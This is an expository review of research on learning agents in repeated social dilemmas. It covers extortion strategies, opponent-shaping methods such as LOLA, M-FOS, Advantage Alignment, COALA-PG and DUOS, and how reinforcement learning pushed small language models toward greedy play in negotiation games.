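Once Y always cooperates, X could raise its payoff from 3.73 to 5 per round by defecting, as Hilbe and colleagues point out. A naive learner in X's position would start defecting, Y would learn to defect in reply, and X would lose the benefit of Y's cooperation. An extortioner must therefore either keep its strategy fixed or take the victim's future learning into account.

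### Making the partner's learning part of the game

*Opponent shaping* is learning that takes account of how one's actions change what the other agent will learn. An early version, LOLA, came from Foerster and colleagues. It calculates the partner's next update from the partner's internal parameters, looks only a few updates ahead at most, and assumes that the partner is a naive learner. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, removed these requirements by treating a whole series of repeated games as one longer game. Their method, M-FOS, works as follows:

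1. M-FOS chooses a policy for the next episode, which is one complete repeated game.
2. The two agents play the episode, and M-FOS receives its return from it as a reward.
3. The partner updates its policy by its own learning rule, and the next episode begins.

After 100 episodes, a standard training algorithm adjusts M-FOS to increase its total reward over the whole series. The partner's updates happen during the series, so M-FOS can learn their effects by trial and error, just as an agent in Gathering can learn how fast apples grow back. This makes shaping an ordinary reward-maximising problem, and M-FOS needs no model of how the partner learns.

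Lu and colleagues used the same payoffs as Foerster and colleagues, with −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round and the learner −2.14. The learner would have done better by always defecting, which guarantees at least −2, so M-FOS was doing more than extorting it. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated often enough, then switched repeatedly between an extortion-like policy and defection. The learner could update only once per episode, so it was always adapting to a policy that M-FOS had already stopped using.

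To remove this lag, Lu and colleagues gave another partner M-FOS's next policy in advance and a thousand gradient steps to find its best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, better than mutual cooperation. The two agents' payoffs lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, as in Press and Dyson's strategies, although nobody had programmed M-FOS to extort. But when two M-FOS agents trained together, they ended up cooperating.

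M-FOS's results against LOLA are less secure. With a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best of many candidate policies, M-FOS averaged −0.73 and LOLA −2.09. With a policy-gradient method, both agents ended close to mutual cooperation, at −1.03 and −1.02. Lu and colleagues reported the better of these two training methods for each pairing. Naive learners, however, lost heavily to M-FOS under both methods. In these small games M-FOS could also read its partner's policy directly, an advantage it would rarely have elsewhere.

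### Does steering work in longer games?

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) introduces Shaper, a simpler version of M-FOS. M-FOS uses one network to play and another to follow the partner's learning. Shaper uses a single network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next, so it can respond to both the partner's last moves and changes in the partner's policy.

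Khan and colleagues tested Shaper in a long repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a grid game called IPD in the Matrix. In the grid game, agents see only part of the board and collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When two agents interact, each cooperates with a probability set by the mix of coins it holds. The table shows both agents' rewards, per step in the first game and per episode in the second.

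| Pair of agents | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | IPD in the Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −2.0 and −2.0 | 5.56 and 5.56 |
| M-FOS and a naive learner | −0.6 and −2.3 | 15.49 and 23.88 |
| Shaper and a naive learner | −0.1 and −2.8 | 22.44 and 21.49 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper defected while its victim cooperated nearly all the time. In the grid game, a naive learner earned almost four times as much with Shaper as with another naive learner. Shaper achieved this by picking up nearly all the coins early on, especially the "defect" coins. This left its partner mainly "cooperate" coins, which it earned rewards from and learned to prefer. The more successful version of M-FOS even earned less than its partner. Steering can therefore produce exploitation or nearly equal cooperation, depending on which earns more reward and which the steering system manages to learn.

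Shaper can also fall back on defection. In one test, the partner stopped learning after two episodes, which had never happened during Shaper's training. Shaper then defected whether the frozen partner was cooperative or not. Its average reward was −0.8, and the partner's was −2.0.

The Coin Game gives weaker evidence. M-FOS beat a naive learner by 44.3 to −24.6, but Khan and colleagues found that an experienced agent could win by taking every coin before a beginner reached it, so the beginner never learned to play. After they changed what the agents could see, Shaper still came out ahead, but so did a simpler agent without memory, because it could often tell from the positions of agents and coins who had just defected.

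### Does extortion spread?

An extortioner of Press and Dyson's kind never scores less than its partner in the standard game, but it can still score poorly. If two extortioners with a factor of 3 meet, each one's surplus must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. The table shows the average payoff to each row's strategy against each column's strategy.

| | Extortioner | Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate |
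|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.73 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| **Always cooperate** | 1.91 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

In a large population with equal numbers of each, the extortioners earn an average of 1.91, tit-for-tat players 2.33 and unconditional cooperators 2.64. If players copy whoever earns more, extortion declines. Any success extortioners have also makes them more common, so they meet each other more often.

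Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated evolution in populations of 100 players. All the players began as extortioners. They tended to copy players with higher payoffs, and new strategies occasionally appeared. The populations moved to *generous* zero-determinant strategies, which reward cooperation and punish defection only mildly. A generous player either gets the full payoff of mutual cooperation or falls further short of it than its partner does. It scores lower than a defector it plays against, but generous players do well with each other.

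The successful strategies were not too generous. In a large population, their shortfall was at most about twice the partner's. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed every strategy that remembers one round, populations spent over 100 times as long near these strategies as expected by chance.

In simulations by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, extortion did well only in very small populations, where beating the few rivals matters more than scoring well overall. Its advantage disappeared above about ten players, but returned when the researchers divided the players into two separate populations, so that extortioners never met each other, and let one population adapt more slowly. The slower population learned to extort the faster one and took over 90% of the surplus.

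The second arrangement is closer to a company's fixed program dealing with other companies' learning programs. A fixed strategy can be an advantage if it is extortionate, but an opponent can exploit one that always cooperates by defecting.

### Partners that refuse

Stewart and Plotkin's result explains why extortion rarely spreads, but it does not help an agent that already faces an extortioner. Press and Dyson compare that situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can only accept it or leave both worse off. Refusing makes sense if the extortioner may change its strategy in response, but otherwise it only lowers the victim's payoff.

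Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reversed the roles by fixing the partner's strategy and letting the extortioner adapt. They looked for "unbending" strategies, against which the extortioner earns less the more it demands. One is a generous strategy that keeps its own payoff twice as far below 3 as the other player's. An extortioner with a factor of 3 gets only 2.20 against it, and the unbending player gets 1.40. If the extortioner lowers its factor towards 1, both payoffs rise towards 3, so an extortioner that adapts to raise its own payoff ends up offering a fair split.

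The unbending player earns 0.51 less per round than it would by giving in, while the extortioner earns 1.53 less. The unbending player benefits from holding out only if the extortioner adapts. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports that such players also stop extortioners from dominating a population arranged on a grid, however large their extortion factor.

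People often refuse to give in to extortion too. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 students each play 60 rounds against an extortionate or a generous program, without telling them it was a program. Students would have earned the most money by always cooperating, whichever program they faced. They cooperated in 34% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 68% with the generous ones. The extortionate programs earned more than their human opponents, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. A student who cooperated 10% less against the stronger extortioner lost about 1.1 cents per round and cost the program 2.9 cents.

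*Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) disputes the conclusion and suggests that the students may have had too little opportunity to learn. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had considered this explanation but objected that students did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complex and offered similar incentives. Over half the students also said that concern for equality had affected their decisions. But this resistance to extortion may depend on the players having similar power. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), extortion emerged readily once some players had more strategic power than others.

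Artificial learners have shown little sign of such resistance. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, none of the agents that trained with M-FOS, except possibly M-FOS itself, learned to accept a loss to discipline it. A naive learner's updates reflect the immediate loss from refusing but not any concession the extortioner might make later.

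## How can self-interested learners reach cooperation without being exploited?

An agent that always defects is safe from extortion, but two such agents each earn 1 per round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. Researchers therefore want learning methods whose agents cooperate with partners that cooperate, lose little to partners that defect, and make cooperation the most rewarding choice for a partner that learns. The agents should learn this behaviour by maximising their own reward, with no built-in concern for their partner's.

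The table compares four strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Strategy | With a partner that always cooperates | With a partner that always defects | Best reply of a patient partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates | Gets 0 per round | Defect |
| Always defect | Defects | Gets 1 per round | Defect |
| Extortion with a factor of 3 | Cooperates in 64% of rounds | Gets 1 in the long run | Cooperate |
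| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates | Gets 0 once, then 1 | Cooperate |

Only tit-for-tat meets every criterion on the list. A programmer can write it in one line for the prisoner's dilemma, but not for a game such as Gathering, where no single action counts as cooperation. In such games an agent has to learn to reciprocate, and naive learning can destroy even existing reciprocity.

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) started two naive learners close to a reciprocal policy. Each could predict the other's move in a single round and respond to the prediction, much as tit-for-tat responds to the last move. They cooperated at first, but this began to decay after a few hundred learning steps. Against a partner that nearly always reciprocates, an agent earns slightly more reward by always cooperating, because it never sets off a chain of retaliation. Each agent therefore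 drifted towards unconditional cooperation, which gave its partner less reason to cooperate.

### Adding the partner's next step to the gradient

LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness", was the first method to change the learning rule itself so that agents keep their reciprocity. Foerster and colleagues derived it as follows, writing θ₁ and θ₂ for the parameters of the two agents' policies and ∇₁ and ∇₂ for slopes with respect to them:

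1. A naive learner moves θ₁ along ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂), the slope of its own expected return.
2. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take one naive step of its own, Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂), where η is the size of that step.
3. It therefore tries to raise its return after the step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small step this is approximately V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).
4. Agent 1's policy affects Δθ₂, because the partner's slope depends on how agent 1 behaves. Differentiating with respect to θ₁, and keeping only this effect in the second term, gives the LOLA gradient:

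∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first term is the naive gradient. In the second term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains when its partner's policy changes, and the cross-derivative ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's policy affects the direction in which the partner learns.

The extra term does not favour cooperation in every game. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the slope of the partner's payoff in its own cooperation is −(1 + p), where p is agent 1's cooperation. The cross-derivative is therefore −1, which means that the more agent 1 cooperates, the faster its partner learns to defect. The extra term is then −η(4 − p), which adds to naive learning's push towards defection.

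Repetition reverses this. Suppose that agent 1 cooperates with probability a after its partner cooperates and b after its partner defects, while the partner cooperates at a steady rate q. Averaged over a long game, the partner's slope in q is

(4 − q)(a − b) − (1 + p), where p = qa + (1 − q)b.

The next table shows the slopes for agent 1 when all these probabilities start at 0.5.

| | Slope in a | Slope in b |
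|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's own payoff, with the partner's policy fixed | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Change in the partner's slope | +3 | −4 |
| That change × 3.5, agent 1's gain per unit of the partner's cooperation | +10.5 | −14 |
| LOLA gradient with η = 0.1 | +0.30 | −2.15 |

A naive learner lowers both a and b. A LOLA agent with η above about 0.07 raises a and lowers b, which moves it towards tit-for-tat. With a smaller η, the naive term dominates and a falls too.

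### How well LOLA works

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the same repeated prisoner's dilemma where two naive learners had averaged −1.98 per round. With exact gradients, two LOLA agents averaged −1.06, close to the −1 of mutual cooperation. By the researchers' measure, 81% of them played tit-for-tat. When the agents estimated their gradients from sampled games, that share fell to 66% and the average payoff to −1.17.

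They also paired different learning rules. Each cell below gives the average payoff to the agent named in the row.

| | Partner is a naive learner | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

A developer who cared only about one agent's reward would choose LOLA whether the other agent was a naive learner or also used LOLA. An agent using a more elaborate version, which treats its partner as a LOLA learner and tries to shape that learning, got −1.17 against a LOLA agent, less than the −1.04 that plain LOLA would have earned. A naive learner also did better with a LOLA partner than with another naive learner, although the LOLA agent gained more.

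In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour when they could read their partner's network directly. The share dropped to about 60% when they had to fit a model of the partner to its observed moves. Many different sets of network weights produce the same behaviour, so an agent cannot tell from the moves which weights its partner is about to adjust. LOLA agents also need to know their partner's payoffs. Each agent assumes that its partner is a naive learner, which is false when both use LOLA.

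That mistake can leave both agents worse off. In Letcher and colleagues' "tandem game", two agents choose numbers x and y and receive −(x + y)² + 2x and −(x + y)² + 2y. Each does best when its own number is large but the sum is not too large. Two naive learners settle where x + y = 1, for a joint payoff of 0. Two LOLA agents with η = 0.1 settle at a sum of about 1.31 and a joint payoff of −0.82, because each raises its own number and expects the other to lower its number in response.

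Letcher and colleagues' alternative, Stable Opponent Shaping, weakens the shaping term when it conflicts with the rest of the gradient, which avoids the loss. But Hutter found that a LOLA agent exploits an agent that uses Stable Opponent Shaping. Developers choosing between the two methods therefore face a prisoner's dilemma. Both do better if both choose Stable Opponent Shaping, but each gains by choosing LOLA.

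### Shaping without imagined updates

The cross-derivative is expensive to compute for large networks and noisy when agents estimate it from sampled games. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a way to shape a partner without it. Their method uses *advantages*. The advantage of an action is the return that an agent can expect after taking it, minus the return it can expect on average in that situation. Ordinary policy-gradient methods make an action more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. Advantage Alignment does the same with an adjusted advantage:

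A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · [Σₖ﹤ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)] · A₂(t)

- A₁(t) is agent 1's own advantage at time t, which a naive learner would use alone.
- The sum in brackets adds up agent 1's earlier advantages, with older ones counted for less. It is positive if the interaction has gone well for agent 1 so far.
- A₂(t) is the partner's advantage at time t. It is positive if the current moves are good for the partner.
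- β sets how strongly the partner's choices depend on the returns it expects.

The product works because the partner counts later rewards when it estimates the value of an earlier move. If agent 1 rewards the partner after good spells and harms it after bad ones, the partner learns that moves leading to good spells raise its own return and moves leading to bad ones lower it.

| Interaction so far, for agent 1 | Effect of the current moves on the partner | Extra term makes agent 1's action |
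|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | More likely |
| Good | Bad | Less likely |
| Bad | Good | Less likely |
| Bad | Bad | More likely |

Suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +1.5 for its partner, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. After a good period worth +2 to agent 1, the adjusted advantage is −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 1.5 = 1.7, so agent 1 learns to cooperate. After a bad period worth −2, it is −3.7, so agent 1 learns to defect. This reciprocity does not require labelling any action as cooperation.

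The derivation assumes that each agent learns to maximise its own return and that the partner picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the partner's expected return from each action. These assumptions let the method avoid simulating the partner's update or computing second derivatives. An agent can use the adjusted advantage in PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and otherwise train as usual. Duque and colleagues also proved that LOLA's extra term has a similar form under certain conditions on how the policies are parameterised, so the two methods rely on much the same mechanism.

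In prisoner's dilemmas of 16 rounds, agents trained with Advantage Alignment learned a policy close to tit-for-tat across 10 training runs. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with copies of themselves and with agents that always cooperated, and agents that always defected did not exploit them. Duque and colleagues also proved that the term Advantage Alignment adds to the learning update is zero at any Nash equilibrium. The term therefore does not disturb cooperation that has become an equilibrium, but it does not help agents leave permanent mutual defection, which is also an equilibrium.

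To calculate A₂, an agent must estimate its partner's returns, which it does in training from the partner's actual rewards. Duque and colleagues made each side's valuations public in a bargaining game because their agents would otherwise have had an unfair advantage over ordinary PPO agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for more than two agents that adds up the products for all the others, but one agent's reward or punishment may then affect partners that did nothing to earn it.

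Advantage Alignment, which researchers have since used to train language models, still needs more independent confirmation. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tried to reproduce existing methods before entering them in a tournament. They left out Advantage Alignment because it did not pass their check.

### Why two extortioners end up cooperating

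Shaping poses a puzzle. An agent that shapes a naive learner usually takes the larger share, yet two agents that shape each other often cooperate on equal terms. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, explain this in three steps, which they tested with exact gradients in the repeated prisoner's dilemma:

1. *Shaping a naive learner produces extortion.* A learning-aware agent learned to extort naive learners even when it started by always defecting.
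2. *Two extortioners push each other towards cooperation.* When two such agents met and continued training, their extortion turned into cooperation.
3. *A mixed population supplies both pressures.* Agents that trained with naive learners and with one another learned to cooperate. Agents that trained only with other learning-aware agents remained stuck in mutual defection.

The second step follows because an agent being extorted earns more by cooperating more. If both agents use extortion, each has a reason to become more cooperative, and neither can keep the larger share.

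The third step explains how far-sighted learners escape mutual defection. Two agents that always defect give each other no evidence that a different policy would change the other's behaviour. Naive, or short-sighted, learners provide this evidence because they visibly respond to reciprocity. Meulemans and colleagues found that permanent mutual defection is no longer a Nash equilibrium when the population includes both kinds of learner. The presence of naive learners, which are the easiest to exploit, allows the far-sighted ones to cooperate.

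The same account led to a test of LOLA. A LOLA agent simulates its partner taking naive learning steps from the partner's current policy. After a few steps, the simulated partner still resembles the real one, which is itself an extortioner, so both pressures are present. After many steps, it becomes an ordinary naive learner, and only the pressure to extort remains. As predicted, LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead and earned little when they looked many steps ahead. The agents that looked many steps ahead had learned to extort, not simply to defect. When Meulemans and colleagues froze one that looked 20 steps ahead and trained a new naive learner against it, the learner gave in to extortion. Adding back a gradient that treats the partner as fixed improved the results.

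These tests used exact payoffs and access to the partner's parameters. For larger problems, Meulemans and colleagues developed COALA-PG, a policy-gradient method that needs neither. Its agent uses a network with a long memory, which lets it observe how a partner changes over many games. A naive partner typically plays a batch of B games in parallel and then updates its policy once, so any action by the COALA-PG agent influences all B games that follow. The rule credits each action with

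(1/B) × (its own reward in the rest of that game + its reward in all B games after the partner's next update).

It then adds up the gradients from the parallel games instead of averaging them. With large batches, one action has only a tiny effect on the partner's update, and averaging would remove that effect from the learning signal.

The weight that training gave to the current game determined whether agents cooperated with one another or defected. COALA-PG agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with one another, without being told which kind of partner they faced. With the same network and population, agents trained by the M-FOS rule, which gives too much weight to the current game, ended up defecting against each other. Lu and colleagues had earlier obtained cooperation between M-FOS agents with a much smaller policy and exact payoffs.

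Meulemans and colleagues also tested agents in CleanUp-lite, a two-player game in which agents earn rewards by picking apples. Apples grow more slowly as a river fills with dirt, but cleaning the river earns nothing. Agents can also "zap" each other, which freezes the target for a while. COALA-PG agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning. The naive partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods, because more apples grew and the agents zapped less. Two COALA-PG agents playing together shared the cleaning more evenly.

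### Varied partners in place of special learning rules

Methods such as COALA-PG divide agents into naive learners, which update often, and learning-aware agents, which update rarely and watch the naive learners change. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* whether one agent could play both roles. A network with memory can adapt during a game without changing its weights, which is called *in-context learning*. An agent that adapts this way behaves like a naive learner within each game, so others can extort it. Ordinary training then changes its weights between games, so it can also learn to extort others.

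Weis and colleagues trained agents to play prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies that remembered only one round. The researchers randomly drew each fixed strategy's five probabilities of cooperating. The agents had to work out from the moves what kind of partner they faced. Some were trained with a standard policy-gradient method, which treats the partner as part of the environment. Others were trained with a new method, in which the agent learns to predict the course of the game and simulates 15 rounds ahead before choosing a move.

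Both methods led to cooperation between learning agents, averaged over 10 training runs. Two changes turned it into defection:

- *No varied partners.* Agents that trained only with another learning agent had no reason to develop general in-context learning.
- *Identification in advance.* When agents received their fixed partner's strategy, or a signal that the partner was a learner, before the first move, they did not need to infer anything from its behaviour.

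According to Weis and colleagues, the second result occurs because more information about a partner stops agents from adapting during the game, and this adaptation gives each agent a way to influence the other. The result is surprising, since more information might seem to make cooperation easier.

The researchers tested this explanation by reproducing its stages one at a time. They first trained an agent against only the random fixed strategies, and it learned to adapt to each one within a game. They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When two of these extortioners trained together, both moved towards cooperation, first within games and then in their weights.

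The last stage was less reliable with the standard policy-gradient method. Pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but in some training runs they later returned to defection. The policy-gradient extortioner had also scored higher against its frozen partner, averaging about 1.25 per round compared with about 0.9 for the simulating agent. Mutual cooperation in this game yields 1. Weis and colleagues suggest that the policy-gradient extortioner had found a complicated strategy aimed at that particular partner's weaknesses.

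These agents do not cooperate with every cooperative partner. Partway through training, they often defected against fixed strategies that did not behave like tit-for-tat. Defecting is the best reply to a partner that never retaliates. The games also had a fixed length of 100 rounds. Weis and colleagues consider this long enough for their small networks to behave as if there were no last round, but a more capable agent that kept count would have reason to defect near the end.

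### Building in a punishment

Another approach, published in October 2026, removes the need for the partner's rewards. It also drops the requirement that cooperation emerge from self-interest alone. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, have an agent estimate its partner's interests by imagining itself in the partner's place. If Q(s, x, y) is the agent's expected return when it takes action x and its partner takes y, and ŷ(x) is the partner's predicted response to x, the agent uses two adjusted values:

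- Cooperative: Q(s, x, y) + c · Q(s, ŷ(x), x)
- Defecting: Q(s, x, y) − d · Q(s, ŷ(x), x)

The second term in each swaps the roles, so it approximates what the partner will receive. The weights c and d set how much this estimate counts. The agent learns one policy that helps the partner and another that harms it.

The cooperative policy is easy to exploit. In a single round of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and c = 1, cooperating against a defector scores 0 + 4 = 4 on the cooperative measure, while defecting scores only 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent keeps cooperating. In Morri and colleagues' experiments with this game, an agent limited to the cooperative policy averaged 0.7 against a PPO learner that averaged 3.7.

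The full method therefore switches between the two policies:

1. The agent starts with the cooperative policy.
2. After each move by its partner, it calculates how much less that move was worth to it than the move a cooperative partner would have been expected to make. It adds these shortfalls to a running total that cannot fall below zero.
3. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses the defecting policy for a set number of steps.
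4. It then resets the total and returns to cooperation.

The table gives the joint payoff when the partner is a PPO learner. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10, and whoever names the lower number gets a bonus at the other's expense.

| Game | Highest possible | Two PPO learners | PPO with a switching agent that is still learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 |
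| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 16.8 |

The PPO learner cooperated because the switching agent's punishments made defection unprofitable. A partner that never learned would still gain a little each time the agent returned to cooperation, so the punishment's threshold and length matter, and the designers set both by hand.

In CleanUp-lite, switching helped less. The joint payoff averaged 14 for two PPO learners, 16 with a switching agent and 18 with a purely cooperative one, with wide variation between runs. The switching agent attempted about twice as many zaps as the cooperative one, and a partner frozen by a zap cannot clean the river. Swapping roles works only if both agents have the same actions and a similar place in the game. Morri and colleagues restricted the method to two players so that it is always clear who defected and whom to punish.

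### Letting training discover the rule

People designed all the learning rules above, but in November 2026 Lee and colleagues reported that training can discover one. Their rule, DUOS, is a neural network that updates another agent's policy. After each match of 20 rounds, DUOS receives the agent's policy, rewards and payoff table, along with the moves that both players made. For each possible result of the previous round, it then adjusts the probability that the agent cooperates next. While in use, it has no access to the partner's policy, rewards or learning rule.

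Lee and colleagues trained DUOS to maximise the agent's return over 100 matches, each time starting from a random policy. At first, 40% of its partners were copies of itself, 40% were naive learners, and the rest nearly always cooperated or nearly always defected. They later added agents trained specifically to exploit it. The mixture resembles the population that Meulemans and colleagues found necessary, and it produced the same two behaviours in the prisoner's dilemma:

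- Two agents using DUOS cooperated in 99.8% of their final rounds. Agents from different training runs cooperated with each other too.
- Against a naive learner, DUOS ended up cooperating in 16.4% of rounds while the learner cooperated in 92.9%. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these rates give DUOS about 4.4 per round and the learner about 0.6, less than it would have got by always defecting.

DUOS exploited the naive learner by steering its learning during the matches, not through the policy DUOS finished with. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS using that final policy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. DUOS protects its user and cooperates with other DUOS learners, but it exploits a partner with a simpler learning rule.

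DUOS had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma tournament, although it earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings. As in Axelrod's tournaments, an agent could score well by cooperating profitably with many partners, without beating any of them. A reconstruction of COALA-PG trained only to shape naive learners came last, which fits the finding that such agents also need to train against each other.

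Results in the Coin Game were weaker. Lee and colleagues used a simpler form of the rule there, which could weaken or reverse each ordinary learning step but not strengthen it. Training left the steps almost unchanged, so DUOS learned like a naive learner and did no shaping.

### When both agents try to steer

The prisoner's dilemma is a favourable case for shaping because mutual cooperation is the natural point of agreement. In the game of *chicken*, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The best reply to a driver who goes straight is to swerve, so there are two stable outcomes in a single round, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. Hutter used these payoffs:

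| | Agent 2 swerves | Agent 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 swerves** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **Agent 1 goes straight** | 40, 0 | −30, −30 |

Two naive learners settle into one of the unequal outcomes, and chance differences at the start decide who swerves. A shaping agent can do better by committing to go straight, so that its partner must either swerve or crash. In Hutter's experiments, an agent that assumed its partner took larger learning steps could win this way and earn nearly 40.

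If both agents use LOLA, they can both go straight and get −30 each. This happened when Hutter used the approximate LOLA gradient, which treats the partner's learning step as small, with a large η (the partner's assumed learning rate). Suppose that the agents adjust their probabilities of swerving directly and both are almost certain to go straight. The naive slope for agent 1 is +30, which pushes it strongly to swerve. With η = 0.1, LOLA adds a term of −280, which outweighs that push, because it predicts that the partner will raise its probability of swerving by 3. A probability cannot rise by more than 1, and the partner makes the same mistaken prediction about agent 1. Stable Opponent Shaping, which was designed to prevent this kind of overconfidence, failed in the same way.

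The exact version of LOLA did better, and at some settings mutual swerving was the most common result. But developers who each picked the best setting for their own agent would not arrive at those settings. When agents at the most profitable setting played each other, they earned close to 30 each in Hutter's version of the prisoner's dilemma but about 20 in chicken, the same average as naive learners.

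Lee and colleagues saw a similar failure between different methods. Shaper and M-FOS had trained only against naive learners and had learned to go straight in chicken. DUOS, using the rule it had learned for the prisoner's dilemma, did not give way to them, and most rounds against them ended in a crash. When Shaper and M-FOS played against copies of themselves, they had the two lowest scores of all the methods in that game.

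## Does reinforcement learning make language models less cooperative?

Most of the agents described so far were small networks that started out acting almost at random. A language model first learns to predict human writing, and its developer then trains it to be helpful and considerate, so it may already tend to cooperate before it meets another agent. Untrained networks learn to defect partly because their partners don't reciprocate at the start. The habits a language model learns from people could in principle supply that early reciprocity.

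In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train small language models for their own reward in three two-player games, and every model family ended up playing greedily. The evidence on larger commercial models is more mixed and harder to interpret, because outsiders can observe how those models behave but rarely know how companies trained them.

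### Three games played in words

The simplest of the three games is a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of this game, so the researchers left out its name and called the moves A and B. Training gave similar results when the number of rounds was random, so the known ending made little difference.

In *Split No-Comm*, two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 points apiece to each agent, and both agents can see all the values. They state at the same time how many of each item they want. If the claims for an item add up to ten or less, both get what they claimed. Otherwise the game divides the ten in proportion to the claims. The agents earn the most in total when each kind of item goes to the agent who values it more.

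*Trust-and-Split* adds conversation and private information. There are only ten coins to divide, and a round runs as follows:

1. Each player receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, which the other cannot see. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the player with the losing hand values each at 1 point.
2. Each player sends the other one message, which may be true or false.
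3. Both claim a number of coins at the same time, and the game divides the coins by the same rule as before.
4. The game reveals both hands and both claims, and the next round begins.

Suppose Alice holds rock, Bob holds scissors, and both say so truthfully. Alice now claims all ten coins, and Bob can claim none or all of them.

| Claims | Alice's points | Bob's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
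| Alice 10, Bob 0 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Alice 10, Bob 10 | 5 × 10 = 50 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 55 |

By claiming everything, Bob gains 5 points and costs Alice 50. He has a reason to hold back only because he will have the winning hand in other rounds. On average each player has it half the time. If "cooperate" means claiming all the coins with a winning hand and none with a losing hand, and "greedy" means always claiming all of them, the average payoffs per round are these, with the row player's listed first:

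| | Partner cooperates | Partner is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| **Greedy** | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with a small temptation. Whatever its partner does, an agent gains 2.5 extra points per round by being greedy, and the partner loses 25. Cooperation is therefore the better choice whenever γ(a − b) × 25 > 2.5, where a − b is again how much more often the partner cooperates after cooperation than after greed. With the discount factor of 0.96 that Piche and colleagues used in this game, a − b need only exceed about 0.10. In the standard prisoner's dilemma it must be at least 0.26, and usually much more. So if reciprocal habits can survive reward training in any game, we would expect them to survive in this one.

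### From cooperative habits to greed

Piche and colleagues used open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each model played against itself. Both players were naive learners trained with GRPO, a policy-gradient method common in language-model training. The researchers started several games from the same random seed so that all of them had the same hands or item values. They then estimated the advantage of the moves in each game by comparing its return with the average return of the others.

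In the prisoner's dilemma, every model began above the greedy payoff of 1 and drifted down towards it. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy players would and then collapsed to the greedy level. The Llama and Gemma models played these two games badly at first and then moved directly to greedy play. Training changed their play from poor to selfish, but they had shown little cooperation beforehand.

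The greedy agents in Split No-Comm claimed all of every item, including those worth less to them. In Trust-and-Split, they truthfully told each other which hand they held, and then both claimed all ten coins. They averaged 27.5 points each, which is the payoff in the table for mutual greed.

When Piche and colleagues added earlier versions of the model as opponents but left the learning rule unchanged, the model still ended up greedy in all three runs of each game. Weis and colleagues had obtained cooperation by training small networks with varied partners. Many of those partners followed random strategies that responded to the agent's moves, so they varied much more than earlier copies of a model that is becoming greedy.

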